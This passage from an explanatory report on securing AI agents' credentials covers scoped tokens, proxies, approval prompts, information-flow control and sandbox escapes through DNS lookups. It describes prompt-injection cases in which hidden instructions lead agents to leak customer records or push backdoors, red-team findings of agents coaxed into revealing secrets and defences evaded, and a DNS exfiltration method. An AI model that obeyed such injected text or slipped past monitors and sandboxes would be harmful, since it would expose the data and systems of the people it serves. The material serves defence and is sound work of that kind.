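The new token can represent the relationship between the employee and the agent in two ways. Under impersonation, it identifies only the employee to the billing system, as though she had made the request herself. Under delegation, it also identifies the agent as acting for her. The standard leaves the choice to the authorization server, but an organisation that wants to trace actions to agents needs delegation. Tracing may still be difficult when a request passes through several systems. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing standards have no consistent way to represent such relationships across different kinds of token. McGuinness proposes one,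 but the proposal is an individual draft, not an agreed standard.

A careless request can produce a broader token than anyone intended. If a client requests several scopes at several services in one token, it gets each of those scopes at each of those services. For example, an agent might need to read the billing system and write to a documentation site. If the harness requests "read" and "write" for both in one token, the agent can also write to the billing system. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this.

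### Permission ceilings

The policy that determines an agent's access can itself be wrong, or an attacker can change it. AWS therefore places several limits on top of one another. An agent runs under a role, whose policy lists what it may do. A permission boundary sets a ceiling that the role can't exceed even if someone later edits its policy. When the agent starts a task, it receives temporary credentials with a session policy that narrows the role further. An organisation can also set rules for all its accounts. Leaving aside some special cases, the agent can do only what every limit allows:

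*E* = *P* ∩ *B* ∩ *S* ∩ *O*

Here *P*, *B*, *S* and *O* are the sets of actions permitted by the role's policy, the boundary, the session policy and the organisation's rules, respectively. The symbol ∩ means that an action must belong to all four sets. If a role may read and write every storage folder in a project, but the session policy permits only reading one of them, the temporary credentials can only read that folder, although the role itself hasn't changed.

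AWS recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. It also suggests limiting where and when a credential works, such as by accepting requests only from the company's cloud network. A thief who copies the credential to a laptop outside that network can't use it, but code running inside the network still can.

The boundary matters most for agents that manage cloud accounts, because those agents may be able to edit policies. Without the boundary, an agent that can change its own role could give itself more access. The boundary works only if the agent can't change it too.

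### Limiting the agent to what the requester may do

An agent that serves a whole company often needs more access than any one employee has. Okta's *How to implement least privilege for AI agents* recommends allowing a request only if both the agent and the person who made it have permission for the action.

With this check, the personnel database from the earlier confused-deputy example would refuse the employee's request for everyone's salary. The check works only if the user's identity reaches the database in a form it can verify. If the agent connects under its own name and just reports who asked, a manipulated agent can report the wrong person.

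Prompt injection can get past this check when the user has a lot of access. In the earlier invoice example, if the user works in finance, both the agent and the user may be allowed to make the injected payment. The payment should still fail, because the task was only to read the invoices. The check therefore has to include the task's limits, *T*, which makes the permitted set *A* ∩ *U* ∩ *T*. The session policy or the narrow scope of an exchanged token can supply *T*.

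The authorisation check also has to happen on every call. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a support agent that keeps relying on authorisation decisions made at start-up. When an attacker compromises a scheduling component, the agent can still call sensitive account functions, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Microsoft likewise wants each downstream service to check the agent's role and scope itself instead of trusting the program that coordinates the agents.

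### Tokens that fail when someone copies them

Anyone who steals a bearer token can use it, even if its permissions are narrow. Using a sender-constrained token also requires a private key that the legitimate client holds.

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) is one way to build such a token. The client creates a public and a private key, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. For each request, the client uses the private key to sign a short statement that includes the request's method, its address and the time. The service checks the signature and rejects the request if the key doesn't match the token. Someone who has only the token can't produce the signature.

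Mutual TLS also ties a token to one client, using the encrypted connection. The client presents a certificate, as the service already does in ordinary TLS, and the service checks that it matches the one named in the token. This check fails if a proxy decrypts the traffic, because the service receives the proxy's certificate instead of the agent's. To make it work, the proxy would have to hold the token and the certificate's private key itself.

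NIST expects DPoP to help in many cases of token theft. Artis is right that a stolen token is useless without the private key, so DPoP should help most when a token leaks without its key, for example through a log, an error message or the model's context. It helps less against a malicious package in the execution environment. If the key is in a file there, the package can copy the token and the key. If separate hardware or a program outside the sandbox holds the key, the package can't copy it but may still be able to request signatures while it runs, as with the SSH helper that Docker makes available.

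### Expiry and revocation

A credential that expires stops working even if nobody notices it was stolen. Its owner can also revoke it early, which works best when each agent has separate credentials. If ten agents share a key and one behaves suspiciously, the owner has to stop all ten or leave the suspect running. Microsoft warns that shared secrets also make it impossible to tell which agent did what.

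Artis proposes four levels of revocation: a single token, all of one agent's tokens, all tokens for one task, and all tokens in a chain of agents that passed work to one another. Under the design, a revocation spreads in less than 30 seconds. Tokens normally last five minutes. An agent with a longer task can renew its token a limited number of times but can't add permissions when it does.

Services often verify a signed token without contacting its issuer, which saves time on every request. Unless the issuer notifies them when it revokes a token, these services may keep accepting it until it expires. Jones and colleagues explain that, in token exchange, revoking the original token doesn't automatically revoke the tokens that a client obtained with it. After an administrator revokes an employee's token, an agent may still be able to act for the employee for several minutes. A short token lifetime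 limits the damage in both cases.

Microsoft therefore advises teams to practise disabling an agent and to check that its tokens stop working. According to Artis, the design's reference implementation can already issue narrow tokens and revoke them at all four levels, but complete mutual authentication between agents and extra checks for critical operations are still planned.

### How long credentials outlast the work

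Artis estimates how much unnecessary access ordinary tokens leave open. In the example, 100 agents perform two-minute tasks with tokens that last 15 minutes, so each token stays valid for 13 minutes after the work ends. Over 1,000 cycles a day, this gives

(15 − 2) minutes × 100 agents × 1,000 tasks = 1,300,000 minutes ≈ 21,667 hours a day.

The inputs don't quite fit together. A thousand two-minute tasks take more than 33 hours, so no agent could do them one after another in a day. An agent working without a break would finish 720 a day, and 100 agents would finish 72,000. Artis elsewhere writes of 1,000 invocations a day and 100 concurrent agents, which could mean 1,000 tasks in total. The surplus would then be only about 217 hours.

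The result also depends heavily on the assumed token lifetime. Artis, in *Stop Credentialing Your AI Agents Like It's 2019*, uses 60 minutes for the same two-minute task. The table shows the daily surplus for that lifetime, the 15 minutes in the example, and the five to ten minutes Artis recommends.

| Token lifetime | Surplus per task | Surplus for 100,000 tasks | Surplus for 72,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
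| 5 minutes | 3 minutes | 5,000 hours | 3,600 hours |
| 10 minutes | 8 minutes | 13,333 hours | 9,600 hours |
| 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 21,667 hours | 15,600 hours |
| 60 minutes | 58 minutes | 96,667 hours | 69,600 hours |

Artis claims that credentials that expire when a task ends reduce the surplus to almost nothing. A five-minute token cuts the surplus by about 77% compared with a 15-minute token, and the rest disappears only if the system also revokes the token when the task ends.

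The calculation measures how long tokens remain valid after their tasks have ended, not how likely they are to be stolen or what a thief could do with them. With Artis's inputs, about 900 surplus tokens would be valid at any moment. If they all gave access to the same database, a thief with one token could do as much as a thief with 900. A single permanent key shared by all 100 agents would even score better on this measure, although it is clearly more dangerous. It would be valid for only 24 hours a day, and none of those hours would count as surplus if at least one agent were always working. The figure is useful for comparing token lifetimes within one system, but not for comparing different systems.

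It also leaves out theft during the task. A malicious package usually runs while the agent is working and can use the token within seconds. Shorter lifetimes help most against thieves who find a token later, for instance in a log, or who collect tokens to sell or use another day.

### The repair agent with its own token

In the invented example, the repair agent started with a developer's token that covered 40 repositories and lasted 90 days. Suppose the code host can instead exchange a workload identity for a token that covers one repository and lasts one hour. When the ticket system assigns a bug, the platform starts a container and attests to its identity. The harness exchanges that identity for a token that can read and write to the affected repository. The token names the agent as the actor and the developer who approved the ticket as the person the agent is acting for. The agent finishes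 in ten minutes, but the token stays valid for another 50 unless the harness revokes it.

If a malicious package copies the token, the thief can read and alter one repository for at most one hour. That is an exposure of at most one repository-hour, compared with 86,400 for the old token and about 6.7 for the proxy with the broad token. By this measure, the narrow token leaves less exposure than the proxy, even though the package can copy it.

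As with the proxy, the figure overstates the protection, because an hour is plenty of time to push a backdoor. The attacker can also wait to use the token until the agent has finished and nobody is watching, which the proxy would prevent. But the token doesn't work on the other 39 repositories.

The narrow token also helps when a bug report contains hidden instructions, because the agent has no access to the other repositories. The agent can still put a backdoor into the repository it is repairing, since it needs write access there. Someone who later finds the backdoor can see which run's token was used for the push and can disable that agent without interrupting repairs elsewhere. If the agent and the package both used the same token, the record won't show which of them made the push.

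### When a service or task doesn't fit

Some services offer only a static API key. NIST criticises such keys because they don't prove who is calling and usually give access to everything the service offers. Replacing the key regularly shortens its life but doesn't narrow its access. Okta concedes that removing all standing access may require changes to every system an agent uses, and suggests doing it in stages. In the meantime, the organisation can put a gateway in front of the service. The gateway holds the static key, and the agent presents a short-lived token that allows only certain operations. This works only because the organisation has also adopted the other school's method of moving the key out of the agent's reach.

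Other services issue short-lived tokens but offer only broad scopes. A code host might have one scope for writing to a repository, which covers both correcting a typo and changing the release scripts. NIST points to several newer specifications for finer control. Rich Authorization Requests let a client describe the access it wants in detail, such as a payment to one account up to a certain amount. Transaction Tokens are meant to carry the details of a request through a chain of services and agents, so that access narrows at each handover. Neither helps until services support it, but in the meantime an organisation can limit a token to a narrower target, such as a single repository, or have a gateway reject particular operations.

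Credentials are harder to narrow when a task's needs are unpredictable. *CB4A* (2026), a draft proposal for a service that issues credentials to agents, gives the example of an agent that needs to write to Slack for one task and administer GitHub for the next. Artis would have the program that starts the agent request the access each task needs, up to a ceiling for the whole application. This gives most tasks much less access than a fixed role would, but the ceiling has to cover the most demanding task. If a model decides what to request after reading untrusted text, instructions hidden in that text can lead it to request everything the ceiling allows. The limits are much more reliable if ordinary software sets them based on the type of task before the model reads anything.

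An agent may also need more access partway through a task. Microsoft recommends starting with a minimal role, adding permissions temporarily, and requiring separate approval for actions such as deleting or exporting data. However, NIST warns that people who receive too many approval requests start to click "allow" by reflex. AWS suggests studying the logs to see which permissions an agent has used. That works well for recurring tasks, though the agent may have used some access it didn't need. AWS also warns against granting more access whenever a request fails, because those grants tend to stay in place.

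A short-lived token offers little protection if a refresh token, like those that the fake Codex interface stole, is stored next to it. In their token exchange standard, Jones and colleagues note that a server will typically not issue a refresh token when a client exchanges one temporary credential for another. But the exchange leaves the original token valid, so if the employee's own login token is in the execution environment, a thief can take that broader token instead. They also warn that if the server doesn't authenticate its clients, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

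The usual reply is to perform the exchange outside the execution environment and pass in only the resulting credential. The agent's code then never has access to a refresh token or an employee's login. If the code can request renewals, a malicious package can also request them while it runs, so the issuer should limit how many it grants.

Narrow tokens also do nothing about old credentials left within an agent's reach. NIST acknowledges that an agent with strictly limited access may still find an orphaned credential and use it to gain more. In the repair example, a forgotten administrator key in the repository's `.env` file would undo most of the benefit of the one-hour token.

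### What governments recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend many of these measures. They advise developers to give each agent its own identity, with its own keys or certificates, and to use mutual TLS for calls between agents and to services. They advise organisations to keep a registry of approved agents, compare it periodically with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent or key that isn't in it. Under their recommendations, agents should have the minimum scope for approved tasks and be unable to change their own privileges. An agent should pass access to another only with approval, or with an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

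The six agencies recommend isolation as well as identity controls. They advise organisations to separate high-risk agents from other systems, to keep agents from writing to their own logs and to avoid relying on any single safeguard. They also go further than the vendors by telling organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many companies already use agents for riskier or more sensitive tasks, and the advice on identity is probably more practical for them.

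NIST's work is at an earlier stage. In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed a project to show how existing identity standards apply to agents inside companies, leaving agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The candidate standards include SPIFFE, OAuth, SCIM (which automates creating and removing identities) and NGAC (which covers detailed access rules). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*).

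Industry had already supported the general approach in replies to a separate NIST request for information, which the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises. Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and the OpenID Foundation were among those who wanted unique agent identities, limited authorisation and revocation at machine speed. Respondents broadly agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are a good foundation but incomplete for agents. Several of these companies would profit from such rules, which weakens their agreement as evidence.

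*Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* is the project's official page at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI". In November 2026 the centre had published a summary of the comments and was still collecting more. It had not yet published the practice guide it had promised in the concept paper, with worked examples from its laboratories. NIST has yet to answer one of the paper's questions, which was how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do.

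## The case for combining the two and checking every request

Nobody can copy a token that stays behind a proxy, but a hijacked agent can still send requests that use it. A malicious package can copy a narrow token from the execution environment, but the copy gives access to only one system for a short time. Some engineers therefore want to keep narrow tokens behind a proxy that checks what each request would do before adding the token.

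Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, made this case in a November 2026 interview with Help Net Security, *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*. He distinguishes how long a credential lives from whether the agent ever holds it, two decisions that people often treat as one. A short life limits how long a leaked credential stays useful, and a proxy limits whether it can leak. An organisation can choose either without the other, but Thakker thinks the strongest set-ups have both. He adds that neither stops a hijacked agent from misusing access it legitimately has.

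### Misuse through a proxy

A proxy that adds a credential to any request an agent makes is, in Thakker's words, "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". He has also seen proxies that pass the caller's own token on to the next service, which gives thieves another place to steal it, and proxies that use one shared credential, so all the agents look the same in the logs. He warns that putting a vault on the same host as the agent only moves the secret. Docker's proxy also runs on the developer's machine, but outside the sandbox, so that warning applies mainly to agents that run directly on the host.

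Thakker describes an exercise for security teams in which a support agent reads a ticket with hidden instructions. Over the next week, the agent includes other customers' records, a few at a time, in its replies to the attacker. It reads its usual data and calls only systems it is allowed to call. No credential leaves the vault. Revoking one may stop the agent, but it doesn't undo everything the attacker did. If the attacker had the agent save an instruction in its memory or a reply template, the agent will read it in the next session and the attack will start again.

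NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, found both theft and misuse in real deployments. It spent six months assessing agents that ranged from simple coding tools to always-on assistants. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, lists four failures that recurred in the agents it could exploit:

- Nothing restricted who could give the agent instructions.
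- The agent had tools that could run arbitrary code.
- Nothing limited outgoing network traffic.
- The agent could read secrets in plain text.

Several agents held one employee's credentials but accepted instructions from anyone on the internal network. The testers could use those credentials through the agents, and often copy them as well. A proxy would have stopped the copying. NVIDIA recommends stopping the misuse by restricting each agent to named users and matching its permissions to the current user's.

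Blocking network traffic didn't always protect the secrets either. The testers gradually persuaded agents to reveal them in the chat, which has to stay open for the agent to be useful. NVIDIA therefore recommends keeping secrets outside both the context and the execution environment and, where possible, using a broker that issues short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens. Its team, which attacks agents professionally, arrived at much the same combination as Thakker. NVIDIA doesn't report how many agents it tested or how many had each fault, and most of those it encountered were connected to a chat service, so the list isn't evidence of how common these failures are elsewhere.

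The testers most often faced protections that relied on system prompts with instructions to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model as a judge. They routinely got past both. NVIDIA mainly recommends enforcing limits in ordinary software that the model can't influence.

### One request through the combined design

Suppose the repair agent has fixed its bug and wants to push the change to the code host. In the combined design, the request goes through these steps:

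1. **Identity.** The proxy verifies the agent's workload identity and finds out which person, if any, the agent is working for. The platform supplies this information, not the agent.
2. **Operation.** The proxy works out what the request would do, such as pushing to a certain branch of a certain repository. The host name alone doesn't show this.
3. **Policy.** The proxy compares the operation with the rules for this agent, person and task. It refuses the request, allows it or holds it until somebody approves it.
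4. **Credential.** If the request may proceed, the proxy obtains a short-lived credential for that call, for example through token exchange.
5. **Attachment.** The proxy adds the credential and forwards the request.
6. **Log.** The proxy records the agent, the person, the task, the operation and the decision.

Because the policy check comes before the credential, a refused request never causes anyone to issue one.

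Whether step 1 includes a person's identity depends on the job. Thakker would let an agent that sorts support tickets act under its own identity alone, since it works for the whole business. An agent that changes infrastructure for an engineer would also carry the engineer's identity, and could do only what both it and the engineer are allowed to do. He would let the agent propose a change itself, but the change would go through the same review as a human's before being applied.

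For step 3, Thakker prefers a list of permitted operations to a list of forbidden ones, because a coding agent will find a command nobody thought to forbid. Under his rules, the repair agent could commit to its own branch and open a pull request, but it couldn't merge, force-push or push to a protected branch. He wants the code host to enforce the branch rules too, so they still apply if the agent gets around its own policy.

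*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, by Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), describes a design in which the data's owner sets the maximum access and whoever builds an agent can only reduce it. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) derives the task's limits from the user's request, so that a request for a summary doesn't permit an export.

A check on each request can also include conditions that a token's scope usually can't express. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* (2026) checks file paths, web addresses, message recipients and the size of anything the agent writes, and then limits the number of calls. Refused calls don't count towards that limit, so an attacker can't use them to exhaust the agent's allowance. Millstone and colleagues also filter the service's response before it reaches the model, so an agent can read a support ticket without seeing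 a password that a customer pasted into it.

Many harnesses can already pause for a check before they run a tool. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists Claude Code, Cursor and LangChain as examples. Such a check covers the command but not everything a script does after it starts. A proxy can inspect the script's outgoing requests but may not be able to determine their purpose, so the two checks complement each other. Both need a sandbox. Teleport's *Secure Agent Environment* explains that without one, the agent's code can find other credentials and connections that bypass the checks.

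GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a related design in production. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the agent has no secrets and reads from GitHub through a read-only service. It can't write to GitHub directly, but it can submit proposed changes to a buffer. After the agent exits, ordinary software checks that the workflow permits each kind of change, enforces limits set by the workflow's author, such as three pull requests per run, and removes secrets and unwanted content. Because the agent has already stopped, the software can consider all its changes together, but the agent can't respond to the effects of a change in the same run.

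### Four arrangements for the repair agent

The invented repair agent can be used to compare the two choices in repository-hours. One repository-hour means an attacker can read and alter one repository for one hour. The developer's broad token covers 40 repositories for 90 days, or 2,160 hours, while the narrow token covers one repository for one hour. Behind a proxy, either token is usable only during the ten-minute session, or one sixth of an hour.

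| Arrangement | Repositories × usable hours | Repository-hours | Repositories exposed to an attack that takes seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent holds broad token | 40 × 2,160 | 86,400 | 40 |
| Broad token behind proxy | 40 × 1/6 | about 6.7 | 40 |
| Agent holds narrow token | 1 × 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Narrow token behind proxy | 1 × 1/6 | about 0.17 | 1 |

These figures assume that the proxy is not compromised, that it applies no policy to the requests, and that it stops adding the token when the session ends. They also assume the worst case, in which malicious code is active for the whole session.

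The broad token behind a proxy exposes as much as the narrow token the agent holds when 40 × *t* = 1, where *t* is the session length in hours. The two are therefore equal at 90 seconds. In any longer session, the broad token exposes more, even though the agent never holds it. If the broad token covered 400 repositories, they would be equal at nine seconds.

For an attack as quick as pushing a backdoor, only the number of repositories matters, and the proxy doesn't change that.

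The results change if the assumptions fail. An assistant that stays on all day with the broad token behind a proxy exposes 40 × 24 = 960 repository-hours. If the token leaks from the proxy, the broad one exposes up to 86,400 and the narrow one at most 1. Suppose, purely for illustration, that this happens in one session out of 100. The average exposure per session would be

broad token: 0.99 × 6.67 + 0.01 × 86,400 ≈ 871 repository-hours

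narrow token: 0.99 × 0.167 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.175 repository-hours

Nearly all of the first figure comes from the one session where the proxy fails. This is the best argument for narrowing a token's scope even when the agent never holds it.

A policy that limits requests to one repository would reduce the figure for the broad token behind the proxy to 0.17 too, but only while the proxy interprets every request correctly. If the code host adds a new interface and the proxy lets requests to it through unchecked, the broad token again gives access to all 40 repositories, while the narrow token still gives access to only one.

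### Keeping the policies current

Millstone and colleagues tested how their checks affected safety and useful work. They ran 3,621 trials in which agents based on four models were given tasks in simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work. A trial failed if protected data reached the agent's context, if an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or if a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, the checks reduced the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%.

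The share of runs in which the agents fulfilled their task also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. However, many of the tasks completed without the checks had involved a failure. In a weighted comparison, the share of runs that were both useful and safe rose by about 22 percentage points.

Millstone and colleagues work for Redpanda, based their design on its production system, and tested a simplified version. They didn't evaluate human approval, the write controls used in production, or rules that count actions over time, so their results are better evidence about controlling what agents read than about controlling what agents change. Even the protection for reading was incomplete, because in four final answers the agent worked out a protected value that had never entered its context.

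Someone also has to maintain the policies. For each service, the proxy needs a description of which request performs which operation, and the service may change its interface at any time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls even sandboxing high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring. The right level of detail is also hard to choose. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones become a burden to maintain. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that a permission set in advance may not suit a later situation.

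Thakker replies that companies already maintain similar rules for the automated pipelines that build and release their software. The repair agent does the same few things each time, so its list of permitted operations would be short. If the policy refuses everything not on that list, an outdated rule will usually stop the agent's work and somebody will notice, whereas an outdated rule in a permissive policy can leave access open undetected.

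An organisation can also save its detailed rules for the operations that could do the most damage. *Coding Agent Sandboxes Don't Solve Credential Authorization*, by the chief executive of Permit.io, which sells authorisation software, divides operations into tiers. The system automatically allows and logs reads, checks the scope of ordinary writes, and requires approval for merging code, deploying it or reading secrets. These replies are convincing for agents with recurring tasks, but weaker for a general assistant whose tasks change every hour, because its policy must be either very broad or constantly revised.

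### Asking a person to approve

Approval is meant to catch what fixed rules can't anticipate. Thakker would require it before an agent that has read untrusted content sends data out or does anything consequential. The approval has to apply to the exact request the person saw, and the system should ask again if the recipient or the file changes. It also has to expire. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of a message that waits in a queue while the recipient's contact details change or someone withdraws the approval.

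The obvious objection is that people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a 97% approval rate in Claude Code, higher than the 93% Anthropic had reported earlier. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic also tested whether 1,053 paid testers would reject a clearly dangerous command shown in one prompt during a coding session. Only 13.6% did. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

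Approval prompts may not show what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`. The request looks routine, but whoever approves it is approving whatever the script contains.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better approval prompts help people reject unsafe actions. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject actions, half of which were unsafe because they broke the user's instructions. The volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe actions with a conventional prompt, and 32.5% when the prompt included the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done. They approved 24.2% when the prompt gave the same facts as the log but stated the combined effect of the agent's actions in one place.

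The benefit of adding information is clear, but the difference between the log and the combined statement could be due to chance. Better prompts also took longer to answer, with a median of about 33 seconds for the combined statement, twice as long as for the conventional prompt. Each volunteer made only 12 decisions, so the study can't show whether people would still read such prompts carefully after a few hundred.

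It therefore makes sense to ask for approval less often. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that automatically approving commands inside a sandbox reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%. But removing prompts helps only if the important ones remain. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes a simulation in which attackers succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system asked about everything and in 62% when it asked about nothing. The result depends on assumptions about how quickly people tire, and other policies do better under different assumptions.

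People also seem to take some questions more seriously than others. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, and users may reject a plan because they want a different feature, so the figures aren't direct evidence that they would spot an attack.

Anthropic hands most of these decisions to a classifier, a model that judges each action before it runs. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. But NVIDIA's testers found that models in this role tend to accept routine commands such as installing a package, which can run an attacker's code.

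These findings are compatible, because a classifier can be much better than a tired person at recognising a plainly dangerous command and still miss a disguised one. Even after improvements, the classifier missed 7% of synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. In the combined design, the classifier would decide only on actions that the fixed rules and the token's scope already permit, and a person would decide on the few that could do serious damage.

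### Permitted operations that do harm in context

Some requests pass every check and still do something the user has forbidden. Hossain and colleagues give the example of an agent that must send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead it to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, and it then asks to send the report to the auditor. The agent is allowed to use the email tool, the user has approved the recipient, and the file name looks normal, so the problem can be seen only in the file's history.

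Requests that are each acceptable can also do harm in large numbers. Thakker reports that agents on one engineer's account spent about $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in roughly 36 hours. A spending limit can stop that, and GitHub's limit on pull requests works in the same way. It's harder to set a limit for the hijacked support agent, which leaks only a few records at a time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* names limits on accumulated actions as one of the two main gaps in current designs.

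To catch the auditor's report, Hossain and colleagues record where each file's contents came from. If an agent writes a file *z* after reading the inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the file inherits the history of all of them:

*L*(*z*) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

*L* is the set of sources in a file's history, and ⊇ means that the history of *z* includes at least everything on the right. The rule is deliberately cautious because it counts inputs that the agent may have read without copying anything from them. In a test, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, it reduced one agent's rate of unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work.

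Tracking where text came from is harder to evade than searching it for malicious instructions, which GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* calls a cat-and-mouse game. Attackers can rephrase an instruction or split it into pieces, but they can't easily change the fact that it came from an outsider.

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague. CaMeL divides the work as follows:

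1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but not the notes, and writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
3. An interpreter runs the program. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, it labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares those labels with a policy and allows or refuses the call.

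Instructions hidden in the notes can distort the summary, but they can't add a step to the program. The policy covers the remaining risk that untrusted text changes a value in a legitimate step, such as the address the summary goes to.

This protection greatly reduces the useful work agents complete. On newly generated test cases in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% of the time with CaMeL, the lowest rate in the comparison. But agents using CaMeL completed only 27.5% of their tasks. With PromptArmor, a competing defence, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and agents completed 90% of their tasks.

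*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller drop in task success when CaMeL was used on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. The drop averaged 21.6 percentage points across five models, and 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models seem to cope better with having to write a program before seeing the data.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's guarantee doesn't automatically extend to several agents working together. When one agent includes untrusted text in a request to another, the second agent treats the whole request as trusted instructions. They built an attack that exploited this, even though every agent was running CaMeL. Their extension sends untrusted data between agents through a separate channel, which the receiving agent's privileged model can't read.

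Across the five models, attacks in the paper's second benchmark succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the extension. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the benchmark can't show how much CaMeL would help the newest models against a more determined attacker.

RTBAS, a related design described in *PACE* (2026), asks the user when it can't establish that an action is safe. This may save some tasks that CaMeL would lose, but it brings back approval fatigue. How a company arranges its agents also affects the trade-off, according to simulations in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026).

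CaMeL works best when the user's request determines the steps in advance. The repair agent fits less well because it must read the bug report and the failing tests before it can decide what to change. If the bug report contains hidden instructions to add a backdoor, the agent can follow them and push the change to the correct branch of the correct repository, under the correct identity. Tracking the origins of the data shows only that the change depends on the bug report, which is true of every legitimate repair. The policy can require a review before the change enters the protected branch, but the reviewer still has to notice the backdoor.

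## What a compromised environment can do without any credential of its own

A malicious package running in the repair agent's environment can read the files the agent is working on and alter what the agent produces, even if the environment contains no credential and no proxy adds one to the package's requests. Depending on how the organisation set up the environment, the package may also be able to send data out, remain there until the next task, or contact internal services that require no login.

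### Reading the files loaded for the task

An agent has to read code to repair it, so an intruder in its environment can read that code too. The same is true of the customer records a support agent needs, and isolation can only limit what else the environment contains.

Developers often share more than the task requires. Docker's clone mode gives the sandbox read-only access to the developer's repository and lets the agent work on a private copy. Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that this stops the agent from changing the original repository but not from reading it. The agent can still read files that Git doesn't track, including any `.env` file. Sharing a folder directly can also expose data outside it. If a file in the folder is a hard link, which is a second name for data that also has a name elsewhere, the agent can read and change that data. Docker's access rules don't prevent this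 because they check only the path inside the folder.

Docker can also create a sandbox without any folder from the host, so the operator copies in only what the task needs. For the repair agent, that means one repository instead of 40. An intruder still gets everything in that repository, including any real customer records saved there as test data. Anthropic advises companies to try unvetted remote tools on fake data first, and it would be sensible to use invented records for test data here too.

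### Sending data out through name lookups

Stolen data is of little use to an attacker until it leaves the environment, so operators often restrict outgoing traffic with an egress allowlist, a list of the outside addresses the environment may contact. But a list that covers web connections may not cover the DNS lookups that come before them.

A program that wants to contact a website asks a DNS resolver for the site's numerical address. If the resolver doesn't have the answer, it passes the question on until it reaches the server responsible for that domain. An attacker who owns a domain can run that server and see every name that reaches it. If malicious code puts stolen data into a made-up name under the domain and looks it up, the attacker receives the data, even though the allowlist would block a connection to the site.

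From version 0.13.0 until Docker fixed the flaw in 0.33.0, the allowlist in Docker Sandboxes applied only to web traffic. According to CVE Program's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), an entry that Docker filed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities in June, the sandbox's DNS server forwarded any name to the host's resolver without checking the list. Docker scored the flaw 5.7 out of 10, or medium, although it rated the possible loss of confidential data as high. On the day of publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation. This is weak evidence that nobody had exploited the flaw, because operators who trusted the allowlist had little reason to examine their DNS lookups.

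One lookup can carry only about 250 characters. Copying a large codebase this way would take many lookups, which an operator might notice, but a customer's name and account number would fit into one.

Other products had similar gaps. The security company BeyondTrust (2026) found that the "Sandbox" mode of AWS's AgentCore Code Interpreter, a service that runs agents' code, let out DNS queries that an attacker could use to control the sandbox interactively. AWS had advertised the mode as completely isolated. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, AWS first called this intended behaviour and changed its documentation instead of the product. It later took further steps, and BeyondTrust reported in April 2026 that data could no longer leave through DNS. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes an earlier flaw, fixed by Anthropic in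 June 2025, that let injected instructions make Claude Code leak API keys from a developer's machine through DNS requests.

NVIDIA recommends limiting DNS lookups to designated, trusted resolvers. This stops code from querying an attacker's resolver directly, but a trusted resolver will still forward queries for the attacker's domain unless it applies the allowlist itself, as Docker's resolver now does.

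### Sending data out through a permitted service

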